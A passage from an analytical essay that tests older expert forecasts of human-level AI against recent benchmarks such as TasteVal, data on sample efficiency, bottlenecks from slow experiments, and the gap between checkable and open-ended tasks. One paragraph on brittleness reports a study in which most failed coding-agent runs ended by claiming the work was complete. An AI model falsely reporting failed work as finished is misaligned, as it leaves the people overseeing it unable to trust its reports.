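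Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results had doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration, so the models' speed in reaching good results was improving much faster than their ability to exceed them.

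METR's own tests also point to fast progress in abilities relevant to AI R&D. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Missing concepts

Littman's 2017 argument that deep networks and RL weren't enough is much weaker now. Two of the main ingredients of today's systems, the transformer network and RL from human preferences, had appeared in papers the month before his conversation with Kaufman. Researchers have since added many methods, but much of the progress came from training larger networks on more text and then applying RL. That progress didn't require the deep understanding of intelligence that Littman thought was missing.

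He could reply that these systems still aren't human-level and that the remaining step needs a new idea. This is hard to refute, because almost any future advance could count as the missing idea. The best candidate is continual learning, which Karpathy also listed and which Sutton's group considers unsolved. Another is the ability to form new concepts from raw data, which *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of a DeepMind report, calls the "abstraction barrier".

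*TasteVal* is weaker evidence for the second candidate than it seems to be. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the tested models' solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either: 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a known method. The test therefore shows that ordinary research progress often doesn't need inventions, but it doesn't show that people would have invented something where the models didn't. Owen and Bye's test is better evidence of a gap, because people had already found the better method.

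### Learning from little experience, and brittleness

Another argument for late dates was that RL agents needed far more practice than people. DQN, for example, needed hundreds of times as much practice at each Atari game as the human player it was compared with. ARC-AGI-3 weakens this argument considerably, because it penalises agents that need many more actions than people do in a game they have never seen.

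Today's models can learn quickly because they had so much training beforehand. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day hears about 220 million by age 20. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 50,000 times as much text. This inefficiency hardly delays AI in areas where text or simulated practice is plentiful. It remains a serious problem for a robot in an unusual factory, or for an assistant that must learn one company's habits over several months.

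Littman's complaint about brittle training is also partly out of date. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, the opposite of what he found in 2017. But finished models can still be unreliable in ways that are hard to notice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of models from several developers running in Anthropic's Claude Code program. Of 849 failed runs, 641 ended with a message that the work was complete. If people have to check everything an agent does, it can't replace them, even when most of its work is good.

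### Experiments that take time

Hall and Uther shared Littman's view that experiments limit progress. Hall told Kruel that much scientific research depends on gathering data, so a shortage of resources holds it back more than a shortage of intelligence. Uther thought an AI would have to learn social skills by interacting with people, and that although it could talk to everyone on Earth at once, some kinds of learning have to happen in sequence.

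This argument still holds for much of science and business. Suppose finding a new drug takes four years and testing it takes six. If AI cut the first stage to a month, the process would still take just over six years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also discuss drug trials, and ask how to make testing faster instead of treating the delay as fixed. They expect the speed of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

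These arguments mainly concern what happens after AI becomes very capable. They bear less on when it will match people at mathematics or programming, where most experiments run inside a computer. Computing power is limited there too, but better judgement can partly make up for it. An AI researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 gets as much from 10 hours of experiments as the expert gets from 23. A researcher who can predict a result may not need to run the experiment at all. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict experimental results from descriptions, and the best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

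### The record of failed forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Péter Gács, a mathematician and computer scientist, cited such early promises when he told Kruel that at least 80 more years would pass before jokes about stupid machines became outdated. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Four of the eight 50% dates in Kruel's table fall within this range.

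One of the optimists' forecasts clearly failed. Loosemore gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2025, leaving only 10% for the possibility that it would not arrive by then. Littman's forecast gave that outcome more than 90%, so on this evidence alone it did at least nine times better. Orseau's forecast implied only about a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2025, so it did nearly as well as Littman's. Since both thought human-level AI was unlikely by 2025, its absence is only weak evidence about which of them forecast better.

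Sceptics have also been wrong about particular abilities. In 2010 Tromp won a $1,000 bet by beating a Go program, but he lost a match to a stronger one little more than a year later. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol years earlier than experts had expected. This record is a good reason to distrust narrow forecasts in either direction, but it doesn't favour late dates. Littman put the chance of human-level AI before 2050 at less than 10%, which now looks much too low because AI already has many of the abilities in Kruel's later question.

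### Whether progress is fastest where success can be checked

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can verify and on open-ended ones. Tromp drew a similar distinction in 2012 between well-defined tasks and real science. RL is an obvious explanation for the gap, since developers can reward a model millions of times for correct proofs or working programs but can't automatically recognise an important research question. The results in mathematics fit this explanation well, as do those in Slay the Spire, a strategy card game with a clear winning condition. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty in six months.

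*TasteVal* contains a more direct test. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models and removed the examples the models would normally use to check their progress.

| Model | Multiplier with scores visible | Multiplier with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Improvement from 4.5 to 5.0 | 8 times | about 9.5 times |

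Hiding the scores cut both multipliers by half or more, so clear feedback seems to matter, although neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks. The newer model's advantage was about as large without visible scores as with them, so the gap between the two conditions wasn't growing in this small test. But the hidden-score tasks still had a single right measure of success, which made them much less open-ended than the research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used. Supporting the claim of a growing chasm would also require results for several generations of models on the same open-ended work, and Kirgis and colleagues had tested only two recent ones.

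A checkable score isn't always enough, either, and the speed and reliability of the check may matter as much as whether one exists. Sol and Fable 5 could measure whether their training methods worked, but they failed to invent a good one. Each measurement took a long training run, and random variation made small gains hard to recognise. In *TasteVal*, scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little random variation.

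Any of several factors other than RL could explain why progress has been faster in fields where answers can be checked. A program that can check answers also helps after training, because a model can make many attempts and keep one that passes. Mathematics and software have unusually large collections of worked examples for pretraining, and companies have a strong commercial reason to make their models better at programming. A mathematics problem also usually includes everything needed to solve it, while an employee has to know the organisation's standards and what colleagues have already tried.

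Some of the gap may also come from how people measure progress. Researchers can run an automatic test on every new model and publish a smooth curve of the scores. Expert reviews take days, so they are rare, and they usually end in a decision to accept or reject. A model that goes from meeting 30% of Epoch's criteria to meeting 65% has improved a great deal, but an employer would reject its work at either level.

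Researchers could isolate the effect of RL by taking two copies of one pretrained model and training only one of them with RL on checkable tasks. Experts would then grade both copies on open-ended work without knowing which was which. If the RL-trained copy improved only on tasks whose answers programs can check, RL would be a good explanation for the gap. If it improved about equally on both kinds of work, the other explanations would become more likely.

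Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might speed up AI research. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill grows as fast in large, messy research projects as in their quickly scored tasks.
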